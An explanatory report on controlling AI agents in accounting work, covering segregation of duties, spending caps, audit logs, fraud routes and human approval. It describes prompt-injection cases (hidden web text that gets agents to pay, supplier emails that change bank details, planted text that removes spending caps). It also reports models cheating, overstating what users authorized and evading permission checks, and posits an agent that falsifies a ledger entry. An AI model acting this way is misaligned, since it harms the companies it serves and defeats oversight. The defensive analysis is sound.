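| Purchasing | Supplier agent | Create supplier records | Finds no Hartwell Services, so it creates one from the invoice |
| Purchasing | Approval agent | Approve complete records | Confirms that the name, address and bank account match the invoice, and approves |
| Accounting | Payment agent | Pay approved suppliers | Finds no earlier payment to Hartwell Services and pays $4,800 |

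Reviewing each system's permissions wouldn't reveal a problem, because no agent can both create and approve a supplier, and the payment agent can do neither. Yet together the three agents created a supplier, approved it and paid it without anyone outside the chain checking. They had separate logins but all relied on the same document. A clerk who phoned Hartwell would have heard about the new name, and ordinary software could have detected that the bank account already belonged to another supplier.

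KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, can combine formerly separate roles in one process. A simple safeguard is to count all the agents in such a process as one person. If they create a supplier, someone else has to approve it. Software can enforce this if each transaction keeps the same number in both systems. Before a payment goes out, the software looks up who created and approved the supplier and blocks the payment if agents did both.

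*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), also from PwC, describes a larger, possibly hypothetical case at an unnamed technology company. Agents in four systems closed sales, recorded revenue, bought outside services and updated commissions. Every action was authorized, and nobody noticed a problem for nine months. An internal audit then found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned after the cost of the outside services.

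The company needed one check that compared each commission with the profit on the deal. Acciarri and Sullivan treat the case as a failure to check segregation of duties across systems, but the duties were already separate, and dividing them further wouldn't have helped. When a process crosses several systems, somebody has to check whether the result makes sense as well as who performed each step.

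### Why two agents may miss the same mistake

An agent that checks another's work, like the supervising agents Gartner proposes, is a weak safeguard if both make the same mistakes. For example, two agents built on the same model might both read 03/04 as March 4 when the supplier meant April 3.

KPMG says that a flaw in a shared model can simultaneously affect every agent that uses it, whereas people in a team tend to notice different things. This is plausible, but KPMG doesn't measure how often it happens. KPMG also warns that an agent may accept another agent's wrong output because its task doesn't include checking it.

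Using a different model for each agent helps only with mistakes that come from the model. It wouldn't have helped in the Hartwell case, where the agents all trusted the same invoice.

### The agent that spent $50,000 on one bad value

Mandiant's second *AI risk and resilience* report of 2026, published in September, covered the growing use of agents that run whole processes. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts one of the report's cases, in which a global financial services company used an agent to investigate discrepancies in its ledger. The agent could read and change the company's billing databases directly.

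The agent came across a corrupted null value, a field with no usable content, and the tool it used to format the record failed. Instead of stopping, the agent tried one correction after another. In less than an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid API calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

That works out to about $3.33 a call. Spread evenly over an hour, it is 250 calls or about $833 a minute. The table shows roughly what different limits would have saved at that pace:

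| Limit | When the agent stops | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when a tool fails and the agent can't resolve the error | Almost at once | A few dollars |
| 100 calls per task | After 24 seconds | $333 |
| $500 a day, checked before each call | After 36 seconds | $500 |
| 20 calls a minute, with no other limit | It keeps going, but slowly | $4,000 after an hour |
| An alert after 5 minutes, and a person who takes 10 more to respond | After 15 minutes | $12,500 |
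| An alert based on the next day's billing data | Too late | $50,000 |

The bottom row describes a real risk. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud logs a call within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data a day later. A company that watches only its billing data would learn of the cost long after the agent had finished. Churchill therefore recommends checking the budget before each paid action and blocking any action that would exceed it.

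A rate cap alone only slows spending, so it works best with a cap on the total. The total should cover all of a department's agents. Otherwise ten agents with $500 each can spend $5,000, and an orchestrator might get around a cap by starting another agent.

The agent also disrupted live transactions, which may have been worse than the $50,000. A spending cap wouldn't prevent that, because changing a record can cost almost nothing. A company also needs to cap how many records an agent can change before a person or software checks the result. If an agent has to update 3,000 supplier records, it can change 50 and wait while software compares them with the originals. A formatting mistake then affects 50 suppliers instead of 3,000. The company also needs to cap the total value of payments. Churchill adds that the agent that disrupted transactions needed only to read the ledger and propose corrections,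 so it should never have had direct write access.

Caps can also stop legitimate work. An agent that normally makes 2,000 calls a day may need 6,000 on the last day of the month, and a cap of 3,000 would halt the month-end close. The company can set a higher cap for those days and warn the agent's owner when the agent is close to it. The owner might raise the cap for one night, but the agent must not be able to raise it.

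### When an agent should stop

An agent should retry an action only if the error may clear on its own. An accounting system that doesn't respond may do so a minute later, but a corrupted value will still be corrupted, so the agent should report it and leave the record alone. A reasonable rule is to allow two retries after a connection problem and none after a data error or a denied permission. The software that runs the agent should count the attempts, because an agent in a loop may not recognize that it is repeating itself.

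A payment may have gone through even if the bank's system doesn't confirm it. The software should look up the payment before trying again, and give both attempts the same reference number so that the bank's system can reject the second as a duplicate.

Stopping halfway through a task can also create problems. If an agent moves a $700 balance from one subsidiary to another and stops after the first entry, the $700 is missing from both sets of books. Both entries should stay in draft until they are ready to post together.

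An ordinary test with a few corrupted records might well have revealed the loop behind the $50,000 mistake before the agent had access to live data. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the mistake because nobody attacked the agent, and this is true of tests that only imitate attackers.

Limits and stop rules don't help when an agent fails to do something. COSO gives the example of an accounting team that automated its accruals based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly cost. Nothing had broken and no limit applied, so the team found the gap only when it compared the month's costs with what it expected.

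### COSO's controls for transactions and workflows

That example comes from COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026. The guidance sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does. Two types cover most of the work in which agents change records. "Automated transaction processing and reconciliation" includes matching invoices with orders and posting entries. "Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution" covers agents that carry out several steps and pass work to people or other agents.

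For each type, Appendix B lists controls under the five parts of COSO's general framework:

| Part of the framework | Transaction processing | Workflows and autonomous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Define who may post what; separate the people who configure the system from those who review its work | Name a person responsible for each workflow; decide which changes need approval |
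| Risk assessment | Consider how large the transactions are and how someone could commit fraud by changing the settings | Test unusual cases; look for conflicts of duties that the AI's decisions create |
| Control activities | Post automatically only above a tested confidence level; send exceptions to a person; lock the settings and require several people to approve a change; periodically redo reconciliations by hand | Simulate changes before using them; require several people to approve them; show users why work went to a particular person |
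| Information and communication | Display open exceptions; record the reason for each override; keep a full audit trail of unattended postings | Tell the people affected when the routing changes; give them a way to dispute it |
| Monitoring | Track errors, reversals and the exception queue; review the results after each change | Check where work went; study overrides and escalations |

The controls on settings are the most useful addition to ordinary accounting practice. Changing a prompt or a confidence level can affect thousands of entries, so COSO wants companies to control these changes as they would a change to the accounting software. One risk it lists is "threshold creep". If the exception queue is too long, a manager may lower the required confidence from 98% to 95%, then to 90%, and the agent will post more entries that nobody reviews. Requiring a second person to approve each change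 makes it harder to lower the threshold casually.

COSO's example of automatic posting combines the controls. A reconciliation agent posts an entry only if its confidence in the match is above a tested level and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough information to decide.

The confidence level needs testing because a model that reports 98% confidence isn't necessarily right 98% of the time. A company can take 1,000 past matches that scored above that level and count the wrong ones. If 30 are wrong, an agent that posts 2,000 entries a month would get about 60 of them wrong.

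Sending exceptions to a person can be slow. In another of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting turned many ordinary matches into exceptions and delayed the month-end close by two days. The delay was much better than posting them all at the wrong exchange rate. The company now checks its currency rates automatically every morning.

COSO also says a company needs stronger evidence when managers approve entries using only the AI's output, because they are relying on it as part of their control over financial reporting. They have to keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how they chose any sample, and show how they resolved exceptions. If a person redoes the matching for all the entries or a sample, COSO doesn't count this as reliance on the AI, and the company may need less evidence.

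That distinction is sensible, but COSO doesn't say how large the sample has to be. A small sample will usually miss a low error rate, so a company could claim that it isn't relying on the agent when in practice it is.

### What an auditor needs to reconstruct one transaction

Acciarri and Sullivan suggest a good test of a company's logs. An auditor picks one transaction at random and asks the company to show every step, from the first request to the final entry, in every system involved. For the second Hartwell payment, the auditor would need these records:

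| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What started the payment? | The email with the invoice, its arrival time and the name of the agent's owner |
| Why did the supplier agent create a new record? | The search it ran and the empty result |
| What were the agents told to do? | Each agent's prompt, settings and model version that day |
| Why did the approval agent accept the supplier? | The fields it compared and the document they came from |
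| Were the agents entitled to act? | Each agent's login and its permissions at the time |
| What changed? | The old and new values in both systems, under one transaction number |
| Did anyone review it? | The reviewer's name, the time and what the screen showed, or a note that nobody did |

The empty search result is the most informative of these because it shows that the agent looked for the new name but not for the bank account or tax number, so the company knows what to fix. An ordinary audit trail would omit the search because it records only changes.

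Asking the agent later why it created the supplier is no substitute for these records, and neither is running the task again.

COSO's list of what to log includes prompts, outputs, model versions, settings and the add-on tools an agent used. To keep sensitive files out of the log, the company can record only a document's location and a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone later edits the document, it will no longer match the code. The original stays under its own access rules, but the company has to keep it for as long as the log.

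The log should be kept where the agent can't edit or delete it. Software can also search it for signs of trouble while the agent is working. In its March report, Mandiant recommends watching for strange sequences of actions, such as reading a database and immediately contacting an outside service, and for sudden jumps in how much text an agent processes.

A company that buys an agent from a vendor may not be able to get all these records. Many companies rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an outside auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG warns that a standard report may not cover the risks of agents, and that the customer may be unable to see or control how the vendor manages the model. Before signing, the company should ask whether it can export the full log and whether the vendor will announce model changes in advance.

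### What COSO leaves to each company

COSO calls the examples in Appendix B illustrative. It gives no confidence level for automatic posting, no maximum error rate and no period for keeping logs. This is understandable in guidance for both small charities and global banks, but two companies could follow it and end up with very different protection. A sensible minimum is to keep logs as long as the invoices and entries they relate to.

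Neither list includes a cap on spending or the number of actions. Sending exceptions to a person should have stopped the agent that spent $50,000, but if that control had failed, nothing else on the list would have limited the bill.

COSO also leaves out its established advice on segregation of duties in ERP systems because it assumes companies already follow that advice. It tells companies to look for conflicts that AI workflows create, but does not explain how to find a conflict spread over two systems, as in the Hartwell case. To find such a conflict, a company has to trace some transactions from start to finish and see whether anyone outside the chain of agents checked them.

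## Fraud carried out through an agent

Hartwell resent its invoice by mistake, but the three agents that paid it would also have paid a thief. An outsider can deceive an agent with a false invoice, a forged request or instructions planted in a document. An employee can use an agent to do things the employee's own login doesn't allow. An agent can also enter or hide something false by itself, because that completes its task. A company has to guard against each separately. Phoning a supplier to confirm a bank account, for example, won't catch an entry that the agent made up.

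### What ordinary fraud costs

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes the most useful baseline. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyzes 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. Two kinds of scheme involve records that companies now let agents change:

| | Billing schemes | Payroll schemes |
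|---|---|---|
| Typical method | Billing the employer through a shell company | Paying an employee who doesn't exist |
| Share of cases | 21% | 10% |
| Median loss | $90,000 | $63,000 |
| Median time before anyone noticed | 14 months | 13 months |

Across all types of fraud, investigators named a lack of controls as the main cause in 33% of cases. In another 19%, the main cause was that somebody had overridden a control, and in 18% it was that managers hadn't reviewed the work. Connecting an agent through a route that skips the company's approval screens can recreate the lack of controls.

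The investigators chose which cases to submit, so the figures show what a typical detected fraud costs but not how common fraud is. They also exclude fraud by outsiders. For that, Eftsure, which sells payment checks, cites a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in its blog post *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*. The survey found that 76% of US organizations had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, though many of those attempts presumably failed.

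### Where a supplier's email can turn into an instruction

Suppose an agent handles the invoice mailbox and can edit supplier records. An email arrives with an invoice for $18,400, apparently from Marlow Print, a regular supplier. The danger is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in a document, email or web page and wrongly treats it as an instruction.

| Step | What the agent reads | Where data can become an instruction |
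|---|---|---|
| Opening the email | The sender, subject and message | Anyone can write the message |
| Reading the invoice | Amounts, dates, the bank account number and notes | The notes may contain planted text, and so may parts of the file that a person can't see |
| Finding the supplier | Marlow's record, including any comments | An agent may have copied planted text there from an earlier email |
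| Matching the invoice | The order and the delivery record | The risk is low if only staff can write in them |
| Choosing an action | Everything it has read so far | The agent may change Marlow's account number because of text from any earlier step |
| Asking for approval | Its own summary | The summary may omit the changed account number |

A language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's text as one long sequence. Developers train it to obey the company and ignore commands in documents, but training doesn't guarantee this, whereas software enforces a permission every time. A company can't solve the problem by removing every request from its incoming mail, because honest suppliers also ask for faster payment or announce a new bank account.

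A fraudster may not need a planted instruction. Copying Marlow's invoice with a different account number might be enough, and the agent would then be following its real instructions with false information. *Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026) describes a payment of this kind that people approved. The invoice, supplier and amount were genuine, but the account number was false. It had been changed because of an email from the managing director's own address, and nobody phoned to check. A tool that searches for planted instructions would not flag such an invoice.

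### Scams that Zscaler found on the web

In mid-2026 the security company Zscaler documented two live campaigns aimed at agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one in which scammers set up a website that posed as a software manual. Text hidden from human visitors presented buying a $3 license as a routine step in fixing an error, so an agent working on a programming task might treat the payment as part of its job.

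Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. The test used no real money and set no spending limit. Four models paid, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family.

The other campaign used an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented the fake site as the official one. No model accepted the fake site when it could also see the real one. When the real site was missing, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. Similarly, an agent that can compare a new bank account number with one the company has already verified is probably more likely to notice a problem than an agent that has only the invoice.

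There is little evidence that the payment scam earned money from agents. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions financial losses, but the description is AI-generated and Zscaler's account documents none. SC Media reports that the scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, though none for the small amount the website requested. Victims could also have paid by card, so the wallet's history doesn't rule out payments by agents.

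Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the scammers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A cap on each payment wouldn't have stopped them, but a fixed list of payees would have blocked even a $3 payment.

### How often planted instructions work

Attack success rates in 2026 tests range from almost zero to more than half. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian and colleagues, reports on a public competition to attack agents. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark published in October. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5.1, including some from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from competition attacks.

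| Test | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and could see the agent's whole conversation | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| October benchmark | Agents from several developers, with no added defenses | 19.6% of runs on average |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 | 1,804 fixed attacks that had worked well across models | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 tries |
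| Gray Swan's benchmark, other developers' models | The same attacks | 9.2% within 15 tries for the best, 24% to 53% for most |
| Trained attacker, Fable 5.1 | Attack software practiced on the same 40 coding scenarios and had 200 attempts at each | 57% of attempts, or 13% with filters for planted text |

Fable 5.1 has both the lowest and the highest rate, so the attacker's skill and preparation matter a great deal. A thief normally can't practice on a company's own agent hundreds of times. The 57% rate is also a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself, because every successful attack in that test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A safeguard passes requests to that model when they look like hacking. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests that it answered directly.

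Invoice handling is closer to the part of Gray Swan's benchmark in which agents use business tools. In that part, attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.0%, even within 15 tries. That is encouraging, but Anthropic reports no test of the trained attacker on that kind of work.

Low rates also tend to be for attacks that developers already know about. In February, VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the agent worked through a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By September, the rate in screen-based work had fallen to 0.07% of attempts for Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario. The tests weren't identical, so the comparison is rough.

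A newer model isn't always safer. In the October benchmark, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4, and only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that Anthropic played down the earlier Fable 5's weaker defense against prompt injection by reporting it beneath a reassuring headline. It notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reports similar declines. Fable 5.1 is no longer current, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's successor to it on November 9.

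Even a 0.1% success rate matters when sending another fraudulent invoice costs almost nothing. If a fraudster sends 1,000 invoices, each with an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. A spending cap may fail if the agent can change it. In *I-HITL* (2026), planted text led seven of ten models to remove a spending cap at least once, though no Claude model did so. The payments company Circle has since warned customers not to give agents access to email.

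### Employees who borrow the agent's authority

Suppose Elena, an accounts clerk, is allowed to enter invoices but not to create suppliers, while the agent is allowed to do both. She tells the agent that the finance director has approved a new consulting firm, which is secretly her own. If the agent adds the firm, she can start sending invoices from it. At $6,400 a month, which is typical of billing schemes in ACFE's data, she would take about $90,000 in 14 months.

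In what security researchers call the "confused deputy" problem, somebody with few rights gets a trusted program with more rights to act for them. This undermines segregation of duties in particular. A dishonest clerk usually needs an accomplice to get a false supplier approved, and a colleague may refuse or report the request. An agent that accepts the clerk's claims removes the need for an accomplice. The median fraud loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together, although larger schemes may need more people.

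A company shouldn't rely on the model to recognize that such a story is false. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The director's approval should therefore be a record in the accounting system that only the director can create. The rule that an agent may act only if both it and the requester have the necessary rights would also block Elena, however convincing she is.

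That rule doesn't stop people who are authorized to control the agent. An administrator could edit its standing instructions so that it skips a check for one supplier. A purchasing manager could raise a friend's prices in the list the agent uses to check invoices. The second approval that COSO wants for changes to an agent's settings should also cover changes to its instructions and the price list.

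### False entries that nobody ordered

A manager can push an agent toward a false entry without meaning to. Suppose the manager tells it to finish the June close by Friday and keep repairs within budget. Repairs are $9,000 over, so the agent records a June repair bill in July. This agent has the right facts but records them falsely, unlike the agent that mistook a double payment for a second repair. Although nobody has stolen anything, June's reported profit is $9,000 too high, and the company's bank may rely on it.

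Published tests show that models sometimes break rules to finish a task. According to Eftsure, the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested broke rules or cheated in cybersecurity tasks, and most didn't acknowledge it when questioned. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often followed instructions to state something false when it judged the harm to be low. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

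These tests used computer security tasks and invented situations, so they can't show how often an agent would falsify a ledger. Evidence from real use is more reassuring. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safeguards or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. But Anthropic's automated tests have limited coverage of very long tasks, and a month-end close is a long task.

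The manager should avoid targets that the agent can meet by changing the records. Asking for an explanation of every overspend is safer than asking for no overspends. Ordinary software can also list every invoice dated June but recorded in July, and an accountant can check whether June's accounts included an estimate for each one.

### Three defenses and what they cost

The strongest defense against planted instructions is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. One model reads Marlow's invoice and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the invoice number, date, amount and bank account number. Ordinary software or a second model then decides what to do from the form alone. Planted text could still put a wrong value in a field, but it couldn't instruct the system to change Marlow's record.

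Each field has to accept only a narrow type of value, because a free-text field would carry the planted instruction across. This means some legitimate information is lost too. If Marlow's email explains that the invoice includes a $600 credit for a damaged delivery, the form may have no field for that, and a clerk has to read the email. If 5% of 2,000 monthly invoices need this and each takes five minutes, the clerk spends about eight hours a month on them.

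Filters that search for planted text are easier to add and don't lose this information, but they miss some attacks. In Anthropic's test with the trained attacker, they let 13% of attempts through.

Confirming bank details protects against false account numbers whether or not the document contains an instruction. Before the company uses a new account, a clerk phones the supplier at a number on file well before the request, as payroll staff should for a changed salary account. Suppose the call costs $10 in staff time and catches 90% of false requests, each of which would otherwise divert a $20,000 payment with only 30% recovered. The call saves $12,600 on average when a request is false, so it pays for itself if more than one request in 1,260 is false.

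The clerk has to place the call rather than accept one. According to Eftsure, an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call in early 2024 with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was an AI-generated fake, and the employee approved transfers worth about $25 million.

The bigger drawback is often delay. If nobody at Marlow answers, the payment has to wait, even when the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. A call also wouldn't expose Elena's consulting firm, because she or a friend could answer the phone. For a new supplier, somebody should also look the firm up in the official company register and ask the department that supposedly hired it what work it did.

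A fixed list of payees works even if a fraudster has completely deceived the agent. The bank or payment system blocks payments to any account that isn't on the list, and the agent can't edit the list. The list has to contain account numbers as well as names, or a fraudster could still use Marlow's name with a different account.

A list of approved payees suits rent, utilities and regular suppliers. Customer refunds and one-off purchases don't fit, so a person has to handle them or add each payee first. Somebody also has to remove suppliers the company no longer uses. The list doesn't stop the agent from paying an inflated bill from an approved supplier, so the company still needs the three-way match.

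### Fraud that an agent may detect better than staff

An agent can compare documents that no clerk has time to read side by side. It might check every line of a year's cleaning invoices against a 40-page contract and find that the supplier charges $45 an hour instead of the agreed $42. It might notice that three supposedly unrelated consulting firms describe their work in the same unusual phrases. In payroll, it could look for someone who draws a salary but never takes leave, attends training or logs in, which may mean the employee doesn't exist. Fixed rules are still better for exact comparisons, such as finding a supplier and an employee with the same bank account.

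An agent needs only read access for this work. But a fraudster could plant text telling it to ignore an invoice, so the exact checks should run separately from the agent.

ACFE found that median losses were 53% lower at organizations that actively monitored their data for fraud, but only 49% of organizations did so. Monitoring may not have caused the difference, because those organizations may have been better run in other ways. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, lists a similar reduction of 55% for management review, which people can do without an agent.

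People also hear things that are never recorded. A clerk may know that the new consulting firm belongs to Elena's brother. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's data, and 55% of those tips came from employees. If a company replaces most of its accounts staff with agents, it loses some of the people most likely to report a fraud.

False alarms limit how useful an agent is for detecting fraud. Suppose 20 of a company's 20,000 invoices are fraudulent, and an agent catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It produces about 216 alerts, 16 for fraudulent invoices and about 200 for honest ones. At half an hour each, checking them takes 108 hours of staff time, which costs much less than a typical $90,000 billing fraud. But some of the false alarms will cast suspicion on an employee.

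Many companies would struggle to justify such an alert. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* found that 25% of organizations use AI or machine learning to look for fraud in their data, up from 18% in 2024. Only 6% felt completely confident explaining how such models reach their decisions. Investigators should therefore respond to an alert by looking for other evidence, such as a contract or a missing delivery, before the company accuses anyone.

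## When human approval catches mistakes and when it does not

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that sent about $894 million to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. Citibank handled Revlon's loan payments and had meant to send $7.8 million in interest, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). The loan wasn't due until 2023. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows that human approvers can miss mistakes too. How often they do depends on what they see, how long they have, and what they can check for themselves.

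### What Citibank's three approvers saw

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could process this interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They therefore had to send the interest to the lenders and divert the principal, the amount Revlon had borrowed, to an account inside the bank. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the user had selected the line "PRINCIPAL" on the screen and entered an internal account next to it. To keep the money in the bank, the user also had to select the lines "FRONT" and "FUND".

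The trial judge found that a contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed that the "PRINCIPAL" line was enough to send the principal to an internal account, which the manager called "wash" when he wrote, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." They all judged the screen by the same mistaken idea of how the software worked, so the two reviews added almost no protection.

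Flexcube also showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. Staff expected the interest to leave, so they would have seen the same warning if they had entered everything correctly.

Three people had approved the payment, and Citibank noticed the error the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021 the trial court let them keep it, under a New York doctrine that can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, finding that the lenders had been on notice of the mistake. That December, more than two years after the payment, all ten remaining creditors agreed to return the money and the judge dismissed the case, BNN Bloomberg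 reported.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

In recent experiments, people reviewing AI agents' work caught between about one in seven and three in four mistakes. The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

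The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an accountant would. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic, which made the comparison, also sells that check. Still, the drop during a session is a reason to worry about any long approval queue.

People can miss mistakes even when they check for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although they did some extra checking in more than nine cases out of ten. When they failed to fix it, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

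Participants often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have totaled zero. An accountant who reviews an agent's ledger entries faces the same problem, because adding up the figures again doesn't show that one is missing.

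In personnel work, reviewers tend to adopt an AI system's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people four minutes per round to choose three of five job candidates, four of whom were about equally qualified. Without AI advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favored that group about 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often shifted their choices toward them.

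Professional experience doesn't necessarily stop people from following a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

Evidence from accounting is thinner. Choi and Xie's study drew on a survey of 277 accountants and detailed data from 79 firms. Murray reports that senior accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software marked it as uncertain. A company that assigns approvals to its most junior clerk because the work is dull may therefore get little protection from mistakes.

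Some research is more encouraging about reviewers with relevant expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Nine found it, but many of those used online workers with no stake in the task. The other four all tested experts on work from their own field. Similarly, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy switched to an AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

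Reviewers can also reject good work. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes research in which auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their skills discounted high-quality AI-based advice. A company should therefore count wrongly rejected payments as well as wrongly approved ones.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. The figure was 93% earlier in 2026, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking the requests, because most requests are harmless. If 99% of an agent's payments are correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

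Other figures suggest many users have stopped reviewing, though. By June 2026, 62% had turned off permission requests at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports of problems with agents and their files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because they might otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request had shown a command without making its effect clear. A user can't tell what a short command will do if it runs a long program stored in another file.

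People review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans and 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections presumably happen because the user changed their mind, not because the agent made a mistake. But a plan is easier to judge than a single command, which often makes sense only as part of the plan.

### What the approval screen should show

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so an approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

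Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used this example to explain an experiment with 80 volunteers. Each saw one of four approval screens and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
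| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The fourth screen showed where the file's contents had come from and what sending it would do. This information came from a separate program's record, not from the agent's description of its own work.

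Most of the improvement came from giving people more evidence. Rearranging the evidence brought a further improvement, but this could be due to chance because only 20 people used each screen. The participants also knew to expect trouble, since half the requests were unsafe. At a company where one payment in 100 is wrong, approvers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

A clearer interface can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new design that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy barely changed.

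A design that points reviewers to the source documents seems to work better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking debt lawsuits in which the debtor hasn't responded. It cited the documents behind its answers. With its help, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt.

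For a supplier payment, the approval screen could read: "$18,400 will go to an account that nobody has paid before. The account number came from an email received yesterday." It should show the account number from the last verified payment beside the new one, with links to both source documents. At Citibank, a useful screen would have shown that $894 million was about to leave the bank when only $7.8 million was due.

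### What one person can review in a day

Suppose an agent sends one accountant 400 payments a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. If the accountant can spend six hours a day on approvals, they can either give each payment 54 seconds or check 180 of them properly.

Suppose also that the payments total $2 million, the largest 180 account for $1.9 million, and 1% of the money is going out wrongly. A quick look catches 30% of the errors and a two-minute check catches 70%. These rates are only illustrative:

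| How the accountant spends six hours | Value of payments reviewed | Wrong payments caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Skims all 400 | $2 million | $6,000 |
| Checks a random 180 | $900,000 | $6,300 |
| Checks the largest 180 | $1.9 million | $13,300 |

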